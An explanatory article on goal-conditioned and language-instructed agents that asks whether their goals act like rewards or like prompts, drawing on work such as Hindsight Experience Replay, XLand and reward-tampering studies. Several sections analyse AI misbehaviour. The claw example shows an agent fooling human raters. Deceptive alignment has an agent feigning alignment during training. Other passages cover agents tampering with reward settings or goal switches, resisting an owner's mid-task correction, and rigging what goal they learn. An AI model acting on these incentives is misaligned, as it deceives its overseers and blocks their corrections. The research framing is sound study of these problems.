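# Goal-Conditioned and Language-Instructed Agents: Do Their Goals Behave Like Rewards or Like Prompts?

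## What is an agent that takes its goal as an input?

A goal-conditioned agent is a trained system that receives its goal as part of its input. It is usually a neural network that controls a robot or a character in a simulated world. The goal may be a pair of coordinates, a picture of the finished job, a logical formula (as in XLand, Google DeepMind's large family of simulated games) or a sentence. Changing the goal should change what the network does without any further training. If the goal is in ordinary language, the system is a language-instructed agent. Examples include DeepMind's SIMA, which takes typed commands in video games, and many robots that laboratories train for kitchen chores.

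Like a program trained to play one video game, a goal-conditioned agent is shaped beforehand by rewards or demonstrations. Unlike that program, it also receives a statement of what to achieve, and a new statement gives it a new task, as a new prompt does for a chatbot. Its training and its stated goal mostly agree. What happens when they conflict is a harder question, and asking it properly requires some vocabulary.

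### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

At each step, an agent receives an observation and produces an action, and the world changes in response. The learned rule that maps observations to actions is its policy, written π. In a modern agent, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, such as a game of Breakout or an attempt to put a cup on a shelf.

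Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) describe reinforcement learning as the problem of learning behaviour by trial and error in a changing environment. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent is trained to maximise its return, which is the total reward over the episode, usually discounted as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The agent never sees the function that computes the rewards. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that it only receives the results for the steps it took. After training, whatever the agent learned from the reward is stored only in its weights.

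Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, without using a reward. The standard version for robots, described in *Look Before Acting* (2026), pairs each recorded sequence of camera images and movements with a sentence. The policy learns to map the images and the sentence to the movements.

### One score, a stated goal, a prompt

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) built the classic example of a fixed-reward agent, one trained on a single unchanging reward that is never stated to it. They applied one network design to seven Atari games, with the screen as input and the change in game score as the reward. During training they set every gain to 1 and every loss to −1, so the reward did not exactly match the score a player would care about. The resulting agent beat a human expert on three of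 the games, but it does not take a goal as an input. Getting it to play Breakout while sparing the bricks would require writing a new reward and training again.

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push a box across a table. For each episode they drew a target position at random, gave it to the policy and kept it fixed until the episode ended. The reward was −1 for every step that left the box farther from the target than a small tolerance, and 0 otherwise. The target is an input like any other, so the same weights produce different pushes for different targets.

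A user asks a language model to translate a letter into French and pastes the letter below the request. The model receives both as text in the same input. Developers trained the model to continue text and then, usually, to produce answers that human raters or automatic checks score well, but nobody wrote a reward function for this letter. If the user asks for a summary instead, the task changes.

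In notation, the Atari player has a policy π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. A goal-conditioned policy is π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s when the goal input is g. To train one by reinforcement, engineers sample a starting state and a goal, run the policy with g among its inputs, and score each step with the reward rule r_g that belongs to that goal. (Mathematically one can treat s and g together as one larger state with a single reward, so "many goals" and "one objective" lie closer than they sound.)

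The experimenter decides which reward r_g goes with each goal g. When a robot arm failed to push a box to its target, Andrychowicz and colleagues replayed the episode with the box's final position as the goal and recomputed the reward, so the failed push counted as a success for the new goal. They could do this because a sequence of movements does not determine its goal, which someone has to assign. They also tested the method on a toy problem in which the agent flips bits until they match a target string. An ordinary learner could solve it with at most 13 bits, while one that also learned from relabelled episodes could solve it with 50.

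### From moving targets to spoken chores

The idea is older than deep learning. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) traces it to work by Schmidhuber and Huber in 1990 and 1991, in which "extra goal-defining input patterns" specified the next task for a system that was learning selective attention.

Most histories start with *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993). Kaelbling wanted an agent whose goal could change while it ran. Her method, DG learning, estimates DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps to goal g when the agent takes action a in situation s. If the agent is already at the goal, the number is zero. Otherwise, it is one step plus the average, over the situations s′ that action a may lead to, of the smallest DG(s′, a′, g) available from there. The policy picks the action with the lowest estimate.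 A companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, gives a delivery robot that people can send on different errands as the typical use, and notes that the method has no reward function, only a named goal. Each step the agent takes can update the estimates for every possible goal, including those it was not pursuing, and with these updates DG learning needed about a tenth of the data of the standard method. *Hierarchical Distance to Goal* (Kaelbling, 1996) adds that a learner that serves as one module in a larger agent should be able to accept new goals as they arrive.

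A table with an entry for every combination of situation, action and goal soon grows too large. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, instead used a single network, V(s, g), to estimate the long-term reward obtainable from state s under goal g. The network could also handle goals that were missing from its training. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, they treated each pellet as a separate goal, given by its screen coordinates, whereas a fixed-reward agent would have had one score for all of them. After training on 29 pellets, the network gave usable estimates for five others. In a maze experiment, they trained on goals in three rooms and tested in a fourth. They report that the policy got only about 24 per cent of the way from random to optimal behaviour, so a network that does well on goals within its training range may still do poorly on goals outside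 it.

Later agents received their goals in words. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), an agent received short commands as it moved through virtual rooms. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) gives the example "pick the red object next to the green object", with a reward of 1 for the right object and −1 for a wrong one. The 2017 paper says its instructions "describe how the agent can obtain rewards". Because the instructions always described the reward accurately during training, good performance could not show whether the agent was obeying them or using them as evidence of where the reward was.

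The experiments did at least require the agent to use the words. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), the agent saw two objects and a single word, such as "chair". The experimenters varied the second object and the colours at random, so the agent could not work out the answer from the picture alone.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) observes that an instruction can describe an end state or a preferred way of acting. *Goal representations for instruction following* (He and Myers, 2023) describes GRIF, a kitchen robot that learned by imitation from 7,000 demonstrations with sentences attached and 47,000 without. Its policy accepts either a sentence or a picture of the desired result. It is poorly suited to commands about the way of acting, such as "pour the water slowly", because a picture of the result shows little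 about how the water was poured.

Many current robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), usually a pretrained model of images and text with an added part that produces movements. VLAs grew out of imitation learning with language, according to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) explains that in two recent VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, the part that produces movements receives the instruction only through internal representations in which the underlying model has already combined it with the camera images. If information from the instruction has been lost by then, later parts of the system can't recover it.

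### A goal as a pair

Colas and colleagues define a goal for a reinforcement learner as a compact representation, which the policy receives, paired with a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards the goal. These are the goal input g and the reward rule r_g described above. The representation may be a label that selects one task from a list, a target position, an image, a sentence, or a set of weights that balances several objectives. The function can measure the distance to a target position, while for a sentence it is a classifier that checks whether the state of the world satisfies the sentence. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) adds a third part, a function that sets the goal's time scale and when the agent should stop pursuing it.

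Colas and colleagues also remark that a goal gets its meaning from both the achievement function, which defines what the world looks like when the goal is met, and the policy, which determines what the agent does about it. Training is meant to make these two meanings agree, but it does so only for the goals and scenes it covers. A robot that learned purely by imitation has only the goal representation, without an achievement function. Its makers may check afterwards whether the cup reached the shelf, but that check was not used to train the policy.

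An agent's aim might lie in any of three places. The first is the reward rule, the standard used to judge success during training. The second is the goal input, which a user can change at any moment. The third is a habit stored in the weights, meaning behaviour that was reliably rewarded or demonstrated in training and that a familiar scene can trigger regardless of the goal input.

Training can easily instil such habits by accident. *LangForce* (2026) trained a robot model with its instructions blanked out and tested it on 24 simulated household tasks. It succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, against 47.8 per cent for the version that received instructions. The test scenes resembled the training scenes so closely that the picture almost determined the right movement. Training therefore put little pressure on the instructed version to use the words, though it may still have used them. A related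 problem arose for He and Myers with GRIF. Their first method matched sentences to scenes but often failed to capture the actual task, so they added comparisons between different tasks in the same scene.

Goal misgeneralization is when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its training reward was meant to teach. For example, the agent may follow a habit instead of a clear command.

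### Four disagreements

When the goal input, the reward rule and the agent's habits all favor the same behavior, an observer can't tell which one controls it. Testing this requires situations where they favor different behaviors. A reward changes the weights during training, so the aim it leaves behind should persist until someone retrains the agent, whereas a prompt works through the current input and should stop mattering once another replaces it. The household examples in the table are invented.

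| Disagreement | Example | Like a reward | Like a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goal against old goal | The robot is carrying a cup to the sink when its owner says "put it on the shelf instead". | It carries on to the sink. | It turns to the shelf and drops the earlier errand. |
| Goal against training habit | In training, the mug in this kitchen always went into the dishwasher. The command is now "put the mug on the table". | It loads the dishwasher. | It puts the mug on the table. |
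| Goal against reward | The command is "dry the floor, but don't use the white towel". The reward counts only how fast the floor dries, and the towel is fastest. | It uses the towel. | It uses the mop and earns less. |
| Instruction against instruction | The owner has said "never open the medicine cabinet". A guest asks for plasters from it. | It does whatever training paid for most, however people phrase or order the two requests. | Its choice depends on what the text says about who asked, when and in what words. |

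The cup is the least clear case. A robot that continues to the sink may be holding the old goal in its short-term memory rather than in its weights, so the experimenter also has to test whether the goal persists after a reset.

The command about the mug is a counterfactual instruction, meaning a feasible command, given in a familiar scene, to do something other than what the robot learned to do there. If the robot loads the dishwasher instead, its behaviour counts as reward-like because it follows past training rather than the current instruction. This applies even if the robot was trained on demonstrations without any reward.

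The towel example is a reward-instruction conflict, a task in which breaking the instruction earns more reward than any way of obeying it. If the conflict appears during training, the rewards will push the policy towards the towel episode after episode. If it appears only after training has ended, the reward function can no longer affect the robot, and the robot's choice shows what it learned from earlier rewards.

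In the medicine cabinet example, a refusal alone is weak evidence of which kind of agent it is, because either kind might refuse. The experimenter has to swap the speakers or reword the requests and see whether the choice changes. Even an agent that counts as prompt-like in all four rows learned to follow instructions through training. "Like a prompt" describes what controls the agent's behaviour now, not how it came to be that way.

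A robot that tries to follow an instruction but executes it badly can also look like one that ignored the instruction. He and Myers separate failures in which the robot attempts the wrong task, or does nothing useful, from failures in which it reaches for the right object but misses the grasp. An experimenter who finds a mug on the floor can learn very little about which kind of failure occurred without video showing where the arm was taking it.

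## Is such a goal part of the reward or an instruction?

Engineers who train a goal-conditioned agent with reinforcement learning use the goal input g in two places. They give it to the policy, where it works as an instruction, and they use it to pick the reward rule r_g, where it works as part of the reward. The two roles can be combined mathematically, but that doesn't fully settle whether the goal is part of the reward or an instruction.

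### One reward for every goal

Training tries to increase the average discounted reward over all the goals it presents:

J(π) = E_g [ E_π [ Σₜ γᵗ r_g(sₜ) ] ]

The inner part is the return for a single goal, where the rule r_g scores the state sₜ at each step t. E_π averages over the chance events in an episode, and E_g averages over the goals, weighted by how often each appears in training.

Now treat the situation and the goal as one larger state, x = (s, g), and define a single function R(x) = r_g(s). As the agent acts, s changes as before and g stays the same. If E_π now also averages over the starting goal, the objective becomes

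J(π) = E_π [ Σₜ γᵗ R(xₜ) ]

The Atari player's objective has this form. R is the same in every episode and rewards the agent for satisfying whichever goal is in the input. Formally, a goal-conditioned agent is a fixed-reward agent that has the goal among its observations. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses similar notation, writing the reward as R(Sₜ; Θ), one function with an adjustable parameter Θ. Conversely, the Breakout player is a goal-conditioned agent with only one possible goal, so showing it the goal would give it no new information.

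Suppose an agent stands between a red door and a blue door. Its input names the red door half the time and the blue door the other half, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for going through the named door and 0 for going through the other. A policy that follows the input gets 1 every time. A policy that always chooses red averages ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, the same as choosing at random. The reward function is fixed, but the agent can maximise it only by using the input, so a fixed reward is compatible with responsiveness to instructions, at least during training.

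How strongly training favours reading the input depends on the mix of goals. If the input specifies red in a share p of the episodes, always choosing red earns an average of p points per episode, and following the input adds only 1 − p. At p = 0.99 the difference is 0.01 points, which is one way that correlated cues in training can leave an agent acting from habit instead of following the input.

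### Where the reward rule for a sentence comes from

"Satisfy the goal in the input" is a definite reward only if there is a test for whether the agent has satisfied the goal. For a target position, the test can be a distance check. For a sentence, engineers working in a simulator can write the test by hand, since the simulator records where every object is and their code can check whether the agent has passed, say, a red door. Each kind of sentence needs its own test, and a test covers only what its author thought to include. If the command is "go quietly through the red door" and the code checks only the agent's position, the word "quietly" never affects the reward, so training doesn't teach the policy to act on it.

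The alternative is to learn the check from examples. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2019) trained one network, the reward model, to classify whether a state satisfies an instruction, and used its output to reward a second network, the policy. They trained the reward model on instructions paired with states that satisfied them, and used the states that the policy reached as counterexamples. As the policy improved, more of those states did satisfy the instruction, so the researchers discarded the ones that the reward model scored highest. Their method needs examples of success for each kind of instruction, but no hand-written check.

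A learned check can also be wrong in ways that a policy will find, so the single reward R is only as faithful to the instruction as the check that produces it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which human feedback was supposed to teach a simulated claw to grab a ball. The policy instead put the claw between the camera and the ball, and the human supervisors rewarded it because this looked like a grasp from the camera's position. If such an agent had received the command "grab the ball", its training would have rewarded something closer to "look as if you are grabbing the ball".

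### What the network may have learned

Even with a perfect check, a high score doesn't show what the network has learned, because different aims or habits can produce identical behaviour on every training episode. A policy that earns 1.0 in the two-door task might have a general aim of following instructions. It might instead have two unrelated habits, going to the red door when the input is "red" and to the blue door when it is "blue". Or it might aim at the reward itself and treat the word as evidence of where the reward is.

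New situations can help distinguish these interpretations. Suppose the experimenter adds a green door and gives the input "green", a word the network knows from other tasks. An agent with a general aim of obeying would go through the green door, while the pair of habits includes no response to that word. To distinguish obedience from an aim at reward, the experimenter could let the agent see that only the blue door gives reward today and then name the red one. An obedient agent would still go through the red door.

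Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use the example of a button and a lamp to show why training scores may not distinguish between aims. Pressing the button turns on the lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight will both press as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light and not with the press, so the data contain a clue about which aim is rewarded, but training selects networks by their behaviour, which is the same for both agents.

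Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways the training objective can enter a mesa-optimizer, a learned network that itself searches for actions serving some objective. A door policy may not search for anything, and so may not be a mesa-optimizer. Training can build the training objective into the mesa-optimizer's own objective, or the mesa-optimizer can learn about it through its inputs, as it might learn any fact about the world. In one version of the second case, which they call corrigible alignment, the mesa-optimizer's own objective "points to" what it has learned, meaning that it pursues whatever that information describes.

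An agent with a general aim of obeying would have this structure. Training would put the pointer in its weights, and each new command would supply the thing pointed at. The parallel is loose, because Hubinger and colleagues meant the whole training objective rather than the target of one episode. Still, it gives one coherent answer to whether the goal is reward or instruction. Training fixes the disposition to follow the input, and the input specifies the particular goal.

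It is unclear whether training would produce such a pointer. A pointer can be compact, since the network does not have to store everything it might be asked to pursue. But the network needs computation to work out what the pointer refers to, and it needs some model of the objective before it can point to it. A pair of habits is probably simpler when there are only two doors, but a rule for reading sentences should be much shorter than a list of ten thousand habits, one for each possible sentence. Ngo and colleagues make a related argument, suggesting that "follow instructions" may be easier for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English". Their example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that also followed them in French. This is decent evidence for a general disposition in a model that had already learned from a great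 deal of text, but weaker evidence about a game agent that learned its few hundred words from scratch.

Obedience could also be a means to some other end. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent whose own objective is to reach corner B of a grid, while training rewards it for reaching corner A. It will run five times, and training can change its weights only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B at once, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both of those runs, its training record looks perfect, it keeps its objective, and it reaches B in the remaining three. This strategy, which they call deceptive alignment, requires an objective that extends beyond a single episode, some model of the training process and an expectation that training will end. An agent that has only ever seen two doors would hardly meet those conditions, and Hubinger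 and colleagues call their analysis of when such conditions lead to deception speculative.

### Does training instil an aim at reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) denies that deep reinforcement learning produces agents that primarily value their reward signal. He writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Rewarding an agent for picking up trash, for example, strengthens whatever in the network leads it to recognise trash, seek it out and put it away. In the two-door task, reward would likewise strengthen the connection between the word "red" and the red door, without necessarily making the agent care about the reward number.

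Turner also objects to reading a reward as a utility function, which states how good each outcome is. If he is right, R(s, g) correctly describes how training scored the network but doesn't establish what the network values. Merging s and g can then show that training maximised a single fixed reward, but not that the agent wants that reward.

The case for expecting an agent to aim at reward is that training selects for that aim. *What goals will AIs have?*, a list of hypotheses from the forecasting group AI Futures, sets out this argument for an imagined language-model agent of about 2027, trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning. If the agent is trying to do anything other than get reinforced, it will score less than it could in some training situations, and training will then change it to care more about reinforcement.

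The same list includes several replies. The two aims may never conflict in training, or may conflict too rarely to matter in a finite number of steps. Most people are not obsessed with their own reinforcement, although learning by reinforcement shaped them too. Developers could also set up situations in which a forbidden action would visibly earn reward, and see whether the agent takes it. Once the agent is far outside its training situations, past rewards no longer determine what it does, so much depends on which aims are easiest for networks to learn.

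The two-door task fits the first reply. Obeying already earns the maximum, so the selection argument does not apply. Suppose that in one episode out of twenty a faulty sensor rewards the door that the input did not name, and that a warning light shows when this is happening. Obeying earns 0.95 on average, while always choosing the rewarded door earns 1.0. Training now favours disobedience when the light is on. It could produce this by giving the network the aim of getting reward, or just by adding a habit of reversing the command when the light is on. Even a conflict between reward and instruction during training therefore does not necessarily reveal the network's aim, and the experimenter still needs a new situation to distinguish the two possibilities.

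As a rule of thumb, Ngo and colleagues suggest that, other things being equal, a network is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. In the version without the fault, going to the red door matches the reward only half the time, so the network is less likely to learn that goal. Going to the named door always matches the reward, and so does raising the recorded score, which is a goal related to the feedback mechanism rather than to the task. Ngo and colleagues add that a goal of the latter kind could emerge even when the reward function contains no mistakes, because interfering with the scoring can raise the score under any reward function. Since both goals correlate perfectly with reward, the rule can't predict which one the network will learn. That depends on the biases of the learning process, such as a bias toward simplicity.

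*What goals will AIs have?* gives probability estimates from three of its contributors for the goals of a hypothetical language-model agent. They put the chance that reinforcement would feature prominently in those goals at 50, 5 and 20 per cent. For written goals, including instructions in a prompt, they gave 25, 5 and 40 per cent. More than one hypothesis can be true, so the figures need not add up to 100. The contributors came closest to agreeing on "if-else compromises", in which an agent pursues one goal in some contexts and a different one in others. All three gave these at least 80 per cent. For example, a robot might follow commands in every room except the kitchen, where an old habit takes over. They disagreed more about "weighted compromises", in which an agent pursues several goals at once and trades them off, giving 40, 90 and 80 per cent. Because the agent is hypothetical and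 the contributors call themselves extremely uncertain, these guesses are mainly useful as a warning against expecting a single answer.

### When the agent can change its own goal

So far g has stayed fixed throughout the episode. But a goal input comes from a source such as a file, a keypad or a person speaking, and the agent may be able to influence it. The larger state then contains a goal gₜ that can change from one step to the next, and the training designer has to decide which version of the goal to use when computing the reward.

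If the reward depends on the current input, the agent maximises Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, gₜ). Suppose γ = 0.9, the commanded door is 10 steps away and reaching it gives a reward of 1. Going there is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Two steps away is a switch that changes the command to "stand on this switch", and using it is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Even a switch that changed the command to a door three steps further on would be worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. In this example, tampering earns more reward whenever the route through the switch to the new goal is shorter than the route to the original goal. The same reward can also lead an agent to resist a change of goal. If its door is only three steps away, it expects 0.73, which would fall to 0.35 if someone changed the goal to the door 10 steps away.

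If the reward follows the original input, the agent maximises Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, g₀) and gains nothing from the switch. But a different problem arises when the owner tries to change the command from red to blue halfway through. If the policy acts on whatever the input currently contains, the agent will go to the blue door and earn nothing, whereas a one-step detour to lock the keypad would preserve a return of 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31. An agent that remembers the original command could ignore the new one and earn 0.35 without the detour. In both cases, training rewards the agent for resisting its owner's correction.

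Everitt and colleagues study the general problem, where Θₜ is the reward setting at step t. In one of their examples, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial setting mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the setting to +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock. Two other squares let the agent flip the two values, one at each square. An optimal agent that maximises the reward it actually receives sets both values to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

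Their first remedy is to have the agent judge all future states by the setting in force when it chooses. At step k it maximises Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θ_k) instead of Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), so a later setting that gives higher rewards has no value in itself. The agent's behaviour then depends on how it plans for its own future actions. If it takes into account that a new setting would change those actions, it has a reason to protect the present one. In the example, this agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though all its later actions will serve the present setting, it has no reason to seek or prevent a change. It does not avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

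Planning that ignores future changes of goal seems better for someone who wants to tell a robot "put it on the shelf instead". However, an agent that plans this way will not protect its goal against accidents, and it may waste effort, for example by moving rocks into the goal area and then clearing them out after a correction. The guarantee also depends on assumptions, including that the goal setting affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A command on a screen that other people can read may break that assumption, because the agent could gain by changing what they see.

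The learning algorithm may influence which kind of planner emerges. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally account for future goal changes. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action at each later step, may ignore them. If so, two agents with the same goals and reward rules could respond differently when someone changes the command.

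### Finding out the goal by asking

An agent may also have to discover its goal while acting, for example by asking someone what they want. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) compare this to a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer. The reward is 10 for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor.

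Suppose a child's goal is to take up whichever career a parent names. If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals a fact. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable when the goal depends only on what the world is like and the agent's history serves only as evidence about that. Formally, P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where R is the reward function, h is the history, and μ runs over the possible worlds. If the mother always answers "banker" and the father always answers "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask.

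A weaker safeguard requires only that the agent cannot change, on average, which goal it will learn. A chess example shows why this is not enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. There is still a one-half probability that the goal is for white to win, so the average is unchanged. But the agent can now earn the reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

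Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a grid with four columns and three rows, where each move reduces the reward by 0.1. A standard agent adopted the first answer it heard. A counterfactual agent used the answer the mother would give if the agent went straight to her, which the researchers treated as the correct goal.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Return by its own reckoning | Return by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's return |
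|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The case in which both parents answer "doctor" is the most relevant to an agent that takes instructions. Until it asks, the standard agent treats both careers as equally likely goals, so going straight to the money is worth half of 10, minus the penalty for a move. If it asks, its goal becomes "doctor", which is worth at most 1. The agent therefore expects more reward if it never hears the instruction, even though it could already predict what the instruction would be.

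The counterfactual remedy works for any such learning process. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with a reward written on a note in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour can replace the note with one it wrote itself. If the instruction instead refers to the reward that would have been there if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by replacing the note.

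Such designs make the agent less flexible. Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it in the imagined case. It also has to predict what would have happened, which can require a lot of computation. In another of their proposals, the agent treats the user's statements as evidence about a fixed underlying goal, but its designers must specify in advance how the statements relate to the goal. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". An owner who wants to change a robot's errand at any moment needs such a process.

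### When the goal never changed in training

These results are about which behaviour would increase the reward of an agent that optimises well and has had the chance to learn about changes of goal. Many goal-conditioned agents have had no such chance. The box-pushing arm of Andrychowicz and colleagues, for instance, kept the same target until the end of every episode. Its current and original goals were always identical, so a reward based on either would have been the same, and training could not reward the arm for looking for an easier goal or for defending the old one.

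When such an agent's goal suddenly changes, its behaviour depends on how its network generalises. A policy without memory, π(a | s, g), has only the new goal to act on, but a network that carries information from one step to the next may still hold traces of the old goal. Finding out whether the new goal or those traces matter more requires changing the goal mid-episode, as DeepMind's researchers did with their XLand agents.

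## What did XLand agents do when their goal was changed mid-episode?

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) briefly reports an experiment in XLand. DeepMind researchers gave trained agents one goal, let them act on it for a minute and then replaced it with another. The agents had never had a goal change mid-episode in training, yet they did about as well on the new goal as agents with no memory of the first minute. This is an early and unusually direct test of whether an agent keeps pursuing an old goal, but how much it proves depends on how XLand defines a goal and where the agent's network uses it.

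*Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, DeepMind's announcement of 27 July 2021, contrasts the XLand project with AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go but had to train separately on each. An XLand task combines a three-dimensional world, a goal for each player and up to two other players. The world has ramps, coloured floors, and cubes, spheres and pyramids that players can carry. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

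### Goals as formulas

Goals in XLand use four physical relations: near (within one metre), on, see and hold. Applying these to particular objects, players and floors gives 212 basic conditions, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the black cube is on the blue floor". A goal consists of options joined by "or", and each option consists of conditions joined by "and". The goals in the evaluation games had at most three options with at most three conditions each, and any condition could be negated.

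One goal in the paper has two options. The agent must hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or else be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. At each step, the reward rule gives every condition a 1 if it is true and a 0 if it is false. An option scores the minimum of its conditions and the goal scores the maximum of its options:

r_g(s) = max over options [ min over conditions in the option ]

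Here is how the reward changes over a few invented moments of play.

| What is happening | Option 1: hold purple, near yellow | Option 2: near yellow, see opponent, opponent not holding yellow | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stands empty-handed by the yellow sphere and faces an opponent who is holding it | min(0, 1) = 0 | min(1, 1, 0) = 0 | 0 |
| The opponent lets go | min(0, 1) = 0 | min(1, 1, 1) = 1 | 1 |
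| The agent turns its back on the opponent | min(0, 1) = 0 | min(1, 0, 1) = 0 | 0 |
| Still facing away, the agent picks up a purple sphere | min(1, 1) = 1 | min(1, 0, 1) = 0 | 1 |

The agent receives the formula as two small grids of numbers, not as a sentence it has to interpret. One grid lists the conditions, and the other marks which of them each option requires or forbids. Stooke and colleagues treat two formulas as the same goal if they give the same reward in every situation. "See a purple sphere or don't see one" is therefore the same goal as "hold a yellow cube or don't hold one", since both always give a reward of 1. So the reward rule checks everything in the goal input, unlike with the command to go "quietly" through a red door, where it doesn't check "quietly".

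About 200 conditions can be combined into more than 10¹⁸ goals that have three options with three conditions each, far too many for an agent to learn a separate habit for each goal. The researchers also removed any training game that matched a test game, even if the two matched only after the colours of the objects were swapped. An agent that does well on the test games must therefore have learned some general way of using the formulas.

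The policy receives its goal at every step but never its reward. (During training, the part of the system that estimates future reward did receive the latest reward, but it does not choose actions.) The policy can therefore detect success only by comparing its observations with the goal formula. Stooke and colleagues found signs that it does this. When they sorted the network's internal activity into clusters, the clusters separated rewarding moments from unrewarding ones with a balanced accuracy of at least 80 per cent. The network also represented whether the conditions in the option it was pursuing were true, but apparently not the conditions in the other options.

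XLand agents don't see their reward, which is useful to an experimenter who changes the goal. An agent that saw its reward could notice that its old behaviour was no longer rewarded and try something else, whereas an XLand agent can learn of the change only from the new formula.

### A memory that does not contain the goal

The researchers built the network around the structure of these formulas and called its central part the goal attention module (GOAT). At each step, the network works as follows.

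1. It processes the camera image, along with signals about any object the agent is holding, and adds the result to a recurrent memory. The goal does not enter at this point, so the same history of observations leaves the same memory under any goal.
2. A small classifier uses the memory to estimate which of the conditions in the goal are true now.
3. A separate part turns the formula into a list of 256 numbers. Together with the classifier's estimates, this list acts as a query on the memory, and an attention mechanism picks out the information relevant to the goal.
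4. The network repeats the query for each option as though that option were the whole goal. For each, it estimates the return the agent would get by pursuing only that option until the end of the episode.
5. It compares these values with its estimate for the whole goal, and bases the next action mainly on whichever version has the highest value.

The comparison in the last step relies on a simple fact about "or". Adding an option to a goal can add rewarding situations but never remove any. The best achievable return for the whole goal, V*(g), is therefore at least as high as the best return for any single option:

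V*(g) ≥ maxᵢ V*(gᵢ)

If the network's estimate for one option is higher than its estimate for the whole goal, either an estimate is wrong or the agent could do better by concentrating on that option. Training pushed the estimate for the whole goal to be at least as high as the estimate for each option, and this held about 90 per cent of the time on goals with several options.

In step 5, the agents used a weighted blend of the options, although the paper's main text describes a switch to the better one. Each option's weight was proportional to e^(v/0.1), where v is its estimated value. With two options, a gap of 0.5 in estimated value gives the better one over 99 per cent of the weight, which is close to a switch. A gap of 0.05 gives it only about 62 per cent.

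In one episode the researchers describe, the goal had three options, including putting a black pyramid on an orange floor and putting the same pyramid near a yellow sphere. At the start, the pyramid and the orange floor were in view, and the sphere was behind the agent. The estimated value of the whole goal was closest to that of the orange-floor option, and the agent picked up the pyramid and began looking for a way to the floor. About 2.5 seconds in, the sphere came into view, the estimated value of the sphere option jumped, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

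The formula did not change during this episode, so the agent was choosing between two options that its goal allowed. The episode still shows that the agent could drop one plan for another within seconds. The agent acts on the reward it predicts under the goal currently in its input, and a different formula produces different predictions from the same memory.

### Replacing the goal after a minute

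In training, every agent kept the same goal for the whole episode. To test the effect of changing the goal partway through, Stooke and colleagues took 500 tasks from the test set whose goals were a single condition, such as being near a certain object. They lengthened the episodes from 900 steps to 1,350. After the first 450 steps, they replaced the agent's goal with a different one, and they scored only the remaining 900 steps. The other players did nothing throughout.

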